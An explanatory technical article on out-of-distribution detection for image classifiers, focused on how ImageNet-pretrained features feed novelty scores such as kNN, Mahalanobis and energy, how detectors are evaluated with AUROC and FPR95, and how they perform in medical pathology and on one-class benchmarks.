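# ImageNet-pretrained features for out-of-distribution detection: how much they help and when the gain disappears

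## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why might borrowed features help?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning system was built for. Image classifiers need it because they have a fixed list of possible answers and return one of them for every image. Suppose a hospital has a classifier that sorts microscope images of small patches of colon tissue into a handful of tissue types. If a filing error sends it a chest X-ray, it still returns a colon tissue type, and may do so with high confidence. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks for OOD detection, that models are often confident on unfamiliar inputs even when entirely wrong. The same thing happens, less visibly, when a slide shows a type of tissue that was missing from the training set.

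*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) lists the misdirected X-ray among the faults that working systems run into. Unexpected tissue is a routine problem in pathology, where fragments of one patient's specimen can end up on another patient's slide. Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2023), in *Tissue contamination challenges the credibility of machine learning models*, cite earlier counts that found such contaminants on up to 3% of slides. To measure the harm, they built a model to detect prostate cancer in needle biopsies, then digitally added patches from a bladder tumour to the biopsy images. Patches covering 0.033 square millimetres produced a false-positive rate of 97%. They chose those patches because the model gave them heavy weight, so the figure reflects a bad case rather than a typical one.

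Training on every condition in advance isn't feasible because many diseases are too rare to provide enough examples. In the gut biopsies studied in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (2024), the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 diseases made up the remaining 10%.

An OOD detector runs alongside the main system and gives each input a novelty score. If the score passes a threshold, the input goes to a person. In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind the system was built for, represented by its training set. OOD data are inputs that belong to none of the ID classes. The definition depends on what an image shows rather than how it looks. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a standard survey, distinguishes semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where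 the classes stay the same but the appearance changes. For example, a familiar type of colon tissue photographed with a new scanner is a covariate shift. Most researchers expect the classifier to handle covariate shift and want the detector to flag only new classes. The survey allows an exception for high-risk uses such as medicine, where a cautious system might reject anything that departs from its training data.

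### Two settings

How a detector works depends on what data its builders have. In one-class detection, they have only normal examples, with no class labels and no examples of anomalies. *Quantitative Benchmarking of Anomaly Detection Methods in Digital Pathology* (2025) describes one use, in which a laboratory testing candidate drugs might have plenty of healthy tissue and want to flag any change from it. Researchers often imitate this setting by treating one class in a labelled dataset as normal and every other class as anomalous. Much of this work is called anomaly detection or novelty detection.

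In the other setting, the detector works alongside a classifier trained on several labelled classes. The system must still classify ordinary inputs correctly, and the detector can use what the classifier has learned. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class, with low confidence taken as a sign of novelty. Some experiments fall between the two settings, treating several classes as normal but withholding their labels.

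When a detector is trained only on normal examples, nothing in the data shows which differences between images matter, and pretrained features can supply that information. A classifier trained with labels already learns features from those labels, so pretrained features help only if they add something to them.

### Kinds of novelty

Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. Researchers call inputs that hardly resemble the ID data far OOD, and those that resemble them closely near OOD. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts OOD slides by difficulty for a classifier that tells the two most common types of lung cancer apart. Slides with a different kind of stain, visibly different in colour, are very far. Brain tumours and melanomas in the usual stain are far. Cancers of the breast, colon or pancreas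 are near, because they share a gland-like structure with one of the two lung cancers. Other lung conditions, including rare lung cancers, are the nearest.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as "far" OOD. For a system built on everyday photographs, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts handwritten digits and street numbers as far. For a system built on stained tissue, Gutbrod and colleagues use far images that are still microscope images, showing cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains. A good result on far OOD in one benchmark may therefore come from a harder test than the same result in another.

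For systems with a narrow subject, a second division, into out-of-domain and in-domain OOD data, is more useful. Out-of-domain data come from a different field, like the chest X-ray given to the colon classifier. In-domain data are unseen classes from the same narrow field, such as a new tissue type on a colon slide. Yang, Kar and colleagues observe that when the ID data are this narrow, the near and far sets of standard benchmarks are all out-of-domain. A detector could therefore pass those benchmarks without being tested on unfamiliar tissue. To test this, the researchers withhold a random third of a dataset's classes, train on the rest, and use the withheld classes as the novel inputs, repeating the procedure with five random selections. The method comes from *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025), which calls such data adjacent OOD and argues that almost no real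 system can rule out inputs that overlap this closely with its training data.

### How to measure a detector

Research on OOD detection commonly reports two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. "Positive" here means accepted as ID, so a false positive is a missed OOD input rather than a false alarm.

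An invented example shows how both work. Twenty ordinary colon slides have novelty scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20. To accept 95% of them, the detector must accept 19, so the threshold goes just above 19 and the slide with a score of 20 becomes a false alarm. The detector then receives five OOD inputs.

| OOD input | Novelty score | Ordinary slides with a lower score | Result at the threshold |
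|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tissue A | 12.5 | 12 | Accepted |
| Unknown tissue B | 17.5 | 17 | Accepted |
| Unknown tissue C | 24.5 | 20 | Flagged |
| Chest X-ray A | 55 | 20 | Flagged |
| Chest X-ray B | 60 | 20 | Flagged |

Two of the five OOD inputs fall below the threshold, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC compares every OOD input with every ordinary slide, which makes 100 pairs. The OOD input has the higher score in 12 + 17 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 89 of them, so AUROC is 89%.

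One measure can change without the other. If the score of tissue A fell from 12.5 to 1.5, AUROC would drop to 78%, but FPR95 would stay at 40% because the detector had already missed that slide. According to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, while FPR95 describes performance at one particular threshold. An average over mixed OOD data can also mislead. The invented detector has an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of zero on the X-rays alone, but on the unknown tissue alone its AUROC is about 82% and it misses two cases out of three.

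The gut-biopsy detector in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* reached an AUROC of 95.0% on stomach samples and 91.0% on colon samples. A hospital would still have to choose a threshold. The one used for FPR95 is set so that one ordinary case in twenty is sent to a person unnecessarily, which means significant extra work in a busy laboratory.

### Where borrowed features come in

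A novelty score requires a measure of distance between images, and raw pixels provide a poor one. Shifting a photograph of tissue a few pixels to the left changes nearly every pixel value without changing the content, and a darker stain has a similar effect. Two images of quite different tissues may also have similar pixel values because both are mostly pink.

A feature extractor is a neural network, usually without its last layer, that turns an image into a vector of numbers, the image's features. In the prostate model of Irmakci and colleagues, the extractor reduces each patch of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values, to 2,048 features. In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) justify detecting outliers in two stages, first extracting features and then measuring novelty among them, on the grounds that distance is far easier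 to quantify between short vectors than between raw images. A simple measure is the distance to the nearest training examples (the kNN score) or to a class average (the Mahalanobis score).

Short vectors alone are not enough, since the features also have to reflect an image's content. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet encourages this by training a network to predict the labels of photographs. ImageNet-1K contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and the larger ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 classes. To predict the labels, the network must give similar features to a dog in sunlight and the same breed in shade, but different features to a dog and a teapot. Its features therefore come to depend more on content and less on light, position and background. The hope is that a network that has learned to distinguish so many things will also place an unfamiliar kind of image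 away from the familiar ones, even in a collection it wasn't trained on.

Self-supervised pretraining uses the images without their labels. In the contrastive version that Xiao and colleagues rely on, the computer makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by shifting or rescaling it, and the network learns to match each copy with its partner. For a copy *i* whose partner is *j*, training reduces the quantity

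$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

Here *z* is a vector computed from a copy's features, sim measures similarity (for example, the cosine of the angle between two vectors), and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch. The loss is small when the two partners' vectors are close together and far from all the others. Xiao and colleagues suspect that supervised networks keep mainly what helps to predict ImageNet's labels, while self-supervised networks retain a broader description of the image, which would suit novelty detection better.

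Once a network has gone through pretraining, there are three common ways to reuse it:

- A frozen extractor stays exactly as it is. The only work on the target data is to compute their features and store them or summarise them.
- A linear probe adds a linear classifier on top of the frozen features. This supplies class predictions and confidence values, and the features themselves do not change.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of the network on the target data, so the features move. They may come to separate the target classes better, and they may also lose distinctions that the original network made.

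Using a frozen pretrained extractor avoids training a new one for every task, as earlier two-stage detectors required. Xiao and colleagues note that this training typically took 1,000 or more passes through the target data, even though out-of-distribution detection is often only a side task.

The contamination study offers some direct support for the intuition. When Irmakci and colleagues mapped the feature space in two dimensions, the contaminant tissue occupied a separate region. The diagnostic models still made errors because they had no mechanism for withholding a prediction when an input's position was unusual, which a detector would provide. However, the map is only an illustration, and the study did not measure how well a detector would have performed.

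This intuition applies only to differences that the pretrained network learned to represent, and features learned for separating dogs from teapots may not distinguish two kinds of colon tissue. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested this case using a kNN score on frozen features from DINOv2, a self-supervised network trained on a much larger collection than ImageNet-1K. With colon tissue as the ID data, FPR95 was 0.1% on chest X-rays and 67.4% on withheld tissue types.

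### The dispute over pretraining

Interest in what pretraining does beyond accuracy owes much to *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), which challenged the need for it in object detection, the task of drawing boxes around objects in photographs. He and colleagues trained the same model on the COCO dataset, about 118,000 images, starting once from ImageNet-pretrained weights and once from random ones. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained version led by 40.3 to 36.8 in average precision, a score out of 100. After 540,000 steps the lead had disappeared, with 41.1 for the pretrained version and 41.3 for the other. Even with 10,000 training images, the two finished level. They concluded that pretraining mostly saves time, unless the target dataset is very small. With 1,000 images, the pretrained model scored 9.9 and the other 3.5. Many medical problems fall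 under this exception. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) accepted the finding about accuracy but disputed the inference that pretraining was unnecessary, since two networks can be equally accurate on familiar images and still behave differently on damaged or unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and colleagues compared networks with and without ImageNet pretraining on several such tests, including OOD detection, where the pretrained networks had the higher average AUROC on all three datasets they tried.

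## How does a detector turn pretrained features into a novelty score?

A pretrained extractor outputs a vector for each image, with no verdict on whether the image is new. A detector reaches that verdict in five steps:

1. Run every training image through the extractor to get its features.
2. Store these features, or summarise them, for example as an average for each class.
3. Run the test image through the same extractor.
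4. Compute a novelty score by comparing the test image's features with the stored features or the summary.
5. Flag the image if the score exceeds a threshold, chosen beforehand on ID images that played no part in step 2.

DN2, from *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020), is one of the simplest detectors of this kind. It resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crops the central 224 by 224, and passes the crop through a frozen ResNet-101, a 101-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. It uses the network's output just before the classification layer, 2,048 numbers per image, as the features.

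Detectors differ mostly in the formula they use at step 4. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) divides the formulas into feature-side scores, which need only the features, and head-side scores, which need the output of a classifier's last layer (its head). A frozen extractor with no head for the target classes can therefore support only feature-side scores.

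### Distance to the nearest training images

DN2 uses the kNN score, the mean squared distance from the test image's features to the *k* nearest training features:

$$s_{\mathrm{kNN}}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z_i\in N_k(z)}\lVert z-z_i\rVert^2$$

Here *z* is the feature vector of the test image *x*, and *N<sub>k</sub>(z)* is the set of the *k* training vectors closest to it.

Suppose an extractor produces only two features, and three training images lie at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A test image at (3,0) has squared distances of 9, 4 and 10 from them. With *k* = 2, the score is the mean of the two smallest distances, 4 and 9, which is 6.5. A test image at (0.5,0), between two of the training images, would score 0.25.

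*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance to the *k*-th neighbour alone, which is 3 in this example. Averaging over *k* neighbours performed about equally well in the paper's comparison.

The kNN score needs no class labels and assumes little about how the features are arranged. It works if ID images cluster together and OOD images fall in sparser regions. Sun and colleagues show that the distance to the *k*-th neighbour can be used to estimate density, since a larger distance means fewer training images nearby. They also prove that a threshold on this distance gives the best decision possible with that density estimate if OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense regions. That condition describes near OOD data poorly, because an unseen tissue type probably lands close to the familiar ones and may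 land among them.

The best *k* depends on the number of training images. Bergman and colleagues usually got the best results with two neighbours on classes with 5,000 or 6,000 training images, though other values did almost as well. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours with the whole ImageNet-1K training set and 10 with a random 1% of it.

An anomaly in the training set is particularly harmful to this score, because any similar anomaly that arrives later will have a close neighbour. When the training set might contain anomalies, Bergman and colleagues first measure each training image's kNN distance to the others and discard the half with the largest distances. DN2 can work with the remaining half because it needs few training images.

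### Distance to a class average

The Mahalanobis score replaces the stored images with a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced it to OOD detection. They compute a mean feature vector μ<sub>c</sub> for each class, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around their class means:

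$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

*N<sub>c</sub>* is the number of training images in class *c*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label of image *i*, and *N* is the total number of images. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean:

$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

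The inverse of the covariance matrix Σ shrinks differences in directions where ID images vary a lot and magnifies them where ID images vary little. For example, a class might have its mean at (0,0), a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. A test image at (2,0) then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2²/4 = 1, while one at (0,2) has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. Both images are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the first is one standard deviation away and the second is four.

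This score assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud (a Gaussian distribution) and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation. If a class consisted of two separate clusters, its mean would fall in the gap between them, and a new kind of image landing in that gap would score close to zero, though the kNN score would still flag it. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test on the features of each class in their own network, and it rejected the Gaussian assumption.

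Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to assume that the features of each class are Gaussian, with a covariance shared across classes. Under that assumption, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. They inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian, though this is not certain because other distributions can produce the same form. The argument is even weaker for a frozen extractor, which was not trained to separate the target classes.

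Small datasets also make the covariance matrix hard to estimate. With 2,048 features, it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and with fewer training images than features, it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, which makes the matrix invertible. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, adds 0.00001. However, directions in which the few training images happened not to vary still get the most weight.

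Lee and colleagues also proposed a fuller version that combines scores from several layers of the network and slightly alters each test image before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as the ID data and street numbers as the OOD data, these additions cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%. Some of the gain from such additions may come from superficial cues. In *What Matters for Out-of-Distribution Detectors using Pre-trained CNN?*, Kim, Lee and Chung (2022) tested the Mahalanobis detector with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of scenes as the OOD data. AUROC was 99.6% on the standard benchmark images, but 87.9% on versions resized to preserve their content, below the 90.2% of plain MSP. They concluded that detectors of this type respond more to properties such as smoothness than to what an image shows. Most later work uses only the features from just before the last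 layer.

### Subtracting what the classes have in common

A Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction in feature space, and a near-OOD image may be unusual in only a few of them. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, try to remove the irrelevant contributions. They fit one extra Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to it:

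$$s_{\mathrm{RMD}}(x)=\min_c\left[\mathrm{MD}_c(z)-\mathrm{MD}_0(z)\right]$$

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts MD<sub>0</sub> from MD<sub>c</sub>, where MD<sub>c</sub> is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c* and MD<sub>0</sub> is the squared distance to the background Gaussian, which has its own mean and covariance. If an image has an unusual value in a direction unrelated to class, both distances rise by about the same amount, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect.

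Ren and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data. Each input had 1,024 features, and only the first was related to class. In that feature, the two ID classes were centred at −1 and +1 and the OOD inputs at −3 and +3, with a standard deviation of 0.25 throughout. An OOD input therefore sits about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds roughly 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every input, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation can easily obscure the extra 64, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 83%, compared with 100% for the relative score.

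Real features behave somewhat like this. Ren and colleagues trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The 120 directions with the most variance separated the two datasets, and the remaining directions mostly added noise. The relative score raised AUROC from 75% to 81%. It helped more with a frozen pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, raising AUROC from 67% to 80%. After fine-tuning, the ordinary score did slightly better, at 94% against 93%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning makes most of the features relevant to the classes, which leaves less to subtract.

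The subtraction also removes real novelty when that novelty lies in a direction the classes share. The method needs at least two labelled classes, because with only one the two Gaussians are identical and every image scores zero. The background distance can be used alone as a score, without labels, but on the same CIFAR pair its AUROC was 53%, little better than chance.

### Why the length of a feature vector matters

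The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and poorly on others that classify images just as accurately. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, attribute much of this difference to the norm, or length, of the feature vectors. If the Gaussian assumption held, the vectors in any one class would have nearly the same length, because random variation averages out over a thousand or so dimensions. They found that the lengths in SwinV2-B, an ImageNet classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, varied far more than this, both within and between classes.

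Those differences in length directly affected the score. Images with longer vectors tended to score as more novel, whether they were ID or OOD, so many OOD images with short vectors escaped detection. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the vectors of OOD images and got worse when they shortened them. The effect of length also explains why the score fails on some images of a single colour or simple noise. These images vary so little that they often produce weak activations throughout the network, and hence short vectors.

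The repair, which Müller and Hein call Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its own length:

$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

Dividing a feature vector by its length keeps only its direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), with lengths of 5 and 10, both become (0.6, 0.8). The detector has to normalise the training features this way before it computes the means and covariance, and then do the same to each test image's features.

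After normalisation, the classes in SwinV2-B had more similar spreads, as the shared covariance requires. The model's FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked by hand to exclude ImageNet objects. Average FPR95 over 44 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD datasets fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images on three networks, counting a test as failed if FPR95 was 10% or more. The ordinary score failed 5, 10 and 14 tests on the three networks, and the normalised score failed none.

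Normalisation did not help three of the 44 networks. Two were vision transformers from a family trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation, and their vector lengths were already well behaved. For one of them, FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3%. All 44 networks were ImageNet classifiers tested with ImageNet as the ID data, so the benefit may differ in size for a frozen extractor applied to, say, colon tissue.

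The kNN score can have the same problem. In the ImageNet experiments of Sun and colleagues, ID images tended to have longer vectors than OOD images, so two ID images could be far apart just because both vectors were long. Normalising the features reduced FPR95 by 61 percentage points. DN2 performs well without normalisation, so the step isn't always essential.

Full normalisation discards any information in the feature vector's length. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, instead divide the vector z by ‖z‖<sup>β</sup>, where β = 0 leaves it unchanged and β = 1 normalises it fully. They choose β from the ID data alone, which typically worked better than using a fixed value. They also found that the reliability of Mahalanobis scores varies substantially with the pretraining data and fine-tuning method, even among modern networks.

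### Scores that need a trained classifier

MSP and the energy score are both computed from logits, the numbers that a classifier's last layer produces, one for each class. A frozen ImageNet network has logits for ImageNet's classes but none for types of colon tissue, so Ren and colleagues could not include MSP when they compared scores on frozen networks. Training a linear probe or fine-tuning the network provides logits for the tissue types.

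Softmax converts the logits *f<sub>1</sub>*, *f<sub>2</sub>* and so on into probabilities that sum to one, and MSP uses the largest. Written so that a higher value means more novel, the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c\frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline score. It assumes that the classifier is less confident on new images than on familiar ones, which can hold even when its confidence on new images is far too high. Their handwritten-digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, yet MSP separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually higher.

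Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image with logits of 12, 7 and 7 and an image with logits of 6, 1 and 1 both get a top probability of 98.7%, although the classifier's response to the first is much stronger. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_c e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

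*T* is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. The two images have energies of −12.01 and −6.01. Higher energy means more novel, so the second image is more likely to be out of distribution. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a street number had almost the same top probability, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

With *T* = 1, the logarithm of the top probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so they partly cancel in MSP. In a test with CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets, replacing MSP with energy cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on textures and street numbers.

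The energy score assumes that familiar images produce larger logits overall, which ordinary training encourages but doesn't guarantee. According to *TriScore* (2026), some classes have systematically larger logits regardless of what an image shows, and this biases the energy score. *TriScore* proposes subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, an earlier improvement on MSP. ODIN applies a high temperature inside the softmax and slightly alters the image to raise the classifier's confidence. On one pair of datasets, it cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. But Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the alteration on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, which a working system wouldn't have. They report that the choice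 of OOD images for tuning seemed unimportant.

| Score | Class labels | Trained classifier | What the detector stores | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | Not needed | Not needed | Features of all training images, or a sample | New images land far from the training images |
| Mahalanobis | Needed for separate class means | Not needed | Class means and one covariance matrix | Classes are oval clouds of the same shape |
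| Relative Mahalanobis | Needed, with at least two classes | Not needed | The same, plus an overall mean and covariance | Novelty shows in the directions that separate classes |
| MSP | Needed to train the classifier | Needed | Nothing extra | New images lower the classifier's confidence |
| Energy | Needed to train the classifier | Needed | Nothing extra | New images produce smaller logits |

No score is best for every network. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best-performing group of scores changed with how the features were arranged and how far the OOD data lay from the ID data. Comparing two extractors with only one score may therefore partly measure how well that score suits each extractor.

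### Memory and time

The kNN score needs the most memory. At four bytes per number, the 2,048 features of one image take up about 8 kilobytes, so 5,000 training images need about 41 megabytes and all of ImageNet-1K needs about 10.5 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis score needs about 25 megabytes for ImageNet's 1,000 class means and the covariance matrix, regardless of the number of training images.

Sun and colleagues timed several scores on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet-1K as the ID data. MSP and energy took 7.04 milliseconds per image, nearly all of it spent running the network. A kNN search through the full training set took 10.31 milliseconds, and the Mahalanobis score took 35.83. The Mahalanobis score was probably slow partly because of how it was implemented. A program can rescale the features once, using the inverse covariance, and then measure ordinary distances to 1,000 class means, which takes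 much less arithmetic than the kNN search's comparisons with 1.28 million training images.

Storing fewer training features also shrinks a kNN search, with little effect on detection. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images, the time fell to 7.04 milliseconds and FPR95 barely changed, from 54.7% to 54.3%. Bergman and colleagues replaced the training features of each CIFAR-10 class with between one and ten cluster centres, and AUROC fell from 92.5% to about 92%. Even a single centre could replace 5,000 images, which suggests that the pretrained network already maps each class to a compact region. For the small datasets common in medicine, the search requires little computation compared with running the network itself.

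### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to come from ID images that the detector hasn't used. Every stored training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and the Mahalanobis means and covariance fit the training images better than new ones. A threshold based on training scores would be too low, so the detector would flag too many ID images as OOD.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which concerns the detection of deliberately manipulated images, gives a rule that works for any novelty score. Sort the scores of *n* held-out ID images from lowest to highest, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and use as the threshold the score in position

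$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 held-out images and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 190th score, and nine held-out images lie above it. If future ID images come from the same source as the held-out ones, the false-alarm rate will be no more than 5% on average over possible held-out sets. The rule also shows how many images a target requires. A 5% target needs at least 19 held-out images and a 1% target at least 99, because with fewer the position falls beyond the end of the list and the detector can never flag anything.

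Simulations in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested an equivalent rule with 250 to 2,500 held-out records. The observed rates were 4.9% to 5.2% for a 5% target and 0.6% to 1.1% for a 1% target.

The rule controls the rate of false alarms but not how many OOD inputs the detector misses. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that balancing the two kinds of error would require examples of OOD data, which are rarely available in advance. At the same threshold, the colon-tissue detector built on DINOv2 caught nearly every chest X-ray but missed most of the withheld tissue types, a difference that the ID scores would not have revealed.

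A threshold can also go out of date. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the features of ordinary slides may move away from the stored ones, raising the false-alarm rate. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers a system that resets its threshold using recent unlabeled inputs, some of which will be OOD and distort the new threshold. The paper's solution is to choose in advance the largest share of OOD inputs to allow for, then set the threshold high enough to keep false alarms within the target for any share up to that limit. Allowing for a larger share makes the detector miss more OOD inputs.

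## How much do pretrained features help when only normal examples are available?

The usual test of one-class detection treats one class of a labelled dataset as normal and all the others as anomalous. The survey *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Hojjati, Ho and Armanfard, 2022) describes this as the most common form of the problem. CIFAR-10 provides ten such problems, one for each class. In one, the detector is given 5,000 photographs of cats and must then distinguish 1,000 new cat photographs from 9,000 images of other classes, such as dogs, trucks and ships. The reported score is the mean AUROC over the ten problems. For CIFAR-100, researchers usually merge the 100 classes into 20 broader groups, each with 2,500 training images.

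The anomalies in these tests are intact pictures of the wrong kind of object. Hojjati and colleagues call these semantic anomalies, as opposed to low-level ones such as a crack in a manufactured part.

### Frozen features against features learned from scratch

Before DN2, the strongest one-class detectors learned their features from the normal images alone. Rotation prediction turns each normal image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains a network to recognise the angle. A network trained only on cats should make more mistakes on trucks, so poor predictions suggest that an image is not normal. Deep SVDD instead trains a network to place all normal images close to one point in feature space and uses an image's distance from that point as its anomaly score.

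DN2 needs no training on the normal images, only a frozen ResNet and a kNN score. On CIFAR-10, Bergman and colleagues report a mean AUROC of 92.5% for DN2, 90.1% for the best rotation-prediction detector and 64.8% for Deep SVDD. They ran similar tests on seven other datasets:

| Dataset | Normal training images per problem | Best rotation-based detector | DN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 90.1% | 92.5% |
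| CIFAR-100, 20 groups | 2,500 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) | 6,000 | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| Cats and dogs | 10,000 | 88.5% | 97.5% |
| Flowers | 10 | 65.9% | 93.9% |
| Birds | about 30 | 64.4% | 95.2% |
| Aerial photographs | about 600 | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| White blood cells | about 60 | 60.5% | 82.9% |

DN2's lead on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from one class. With aeroplanes as the normal class, DN2 scored 93.9% and the rotation detector 77.5%, and this gap accounts for two-thirds of the difference between their averages. Over the other nine classes, DN2 led by less than a point on average. It scored lower than the rotation detector on birds (85.5% against 87.3%), horses (93.6% against 96.5%) and, by a tenth of a point, ships.

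The gains are far larger on flowers and birds, where at most a few dozen training images are available. Bergman and colleagues saw the same pattern when they reduced the CIFAR-10 training set. DN2 still worked well with 10 images, while a rotation-based detector quickly got worse as the set shrank. He and colleagues likewise found that, in object detection, pretraining matters most when the target dataset is very small.

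The aerial and blood-cell results are harder to interpret. Neither kind of image has a natural upright position, which makes rotation prediction ineffective, so part of DN2's margin comes from the weakness of the method it was compared with. The blood-cell test set is also small, with about 60 images, of which about 15 are normal in each problem. On Fashion-MNIST, where clothing has an upright position and training images are plentiful, the two approaches scored almost the same. Xiao and colleagues cite another rotation-prediction detector, trained without outside images, that scored 95.8% on Fashion-MNIST, higher than DN2.

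Scores for the same method also differ between papers. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports 94.1% for DN2 on CIFAR-100 and 87.4% on blood cells, each more than four points above the figure in the original DN2 paper. The scores differ this much even though three of *PANDA*'s four authors also wrote the DN2 paper, so small differences between results from separate papers don't mean much.

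### Supervised and self-supervised pretraining

DN2 uses a network trained with ImageNet's labels. Xiao and colleagues suspected that such networks discard too much information, so they compared two frozen ResNet-50 networks, one trained with the labels and one trained with SimCLRv2, a contrastive method. They grouped the features of the normal examples into a few clusters and scored each test example by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster mean.

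The self-supervised network did better on CIFAR-10 (93.8% against 86.2%), CIFAR-100 (92.6% against 87.1%) and cats and dogs (94.8% against 89.4%). The supervised network was slightly ahead on 30 classes taken from ImageNet (99.8% against 99.4%). That is consistent with their suspicion, since features that mainly separate ImageNet's classes should work best on those classes.

However, the supervised network's deficit may be largely due to the choice of score. DN2 reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 with supervised features and a kNN score. *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection* (Reiss and Hoshen, 2021) reports 95.8% for a version that compares only the directions of the feature vectors. This is higher than Xiao and colleagues' self-supervised result, although the networks differed in size.

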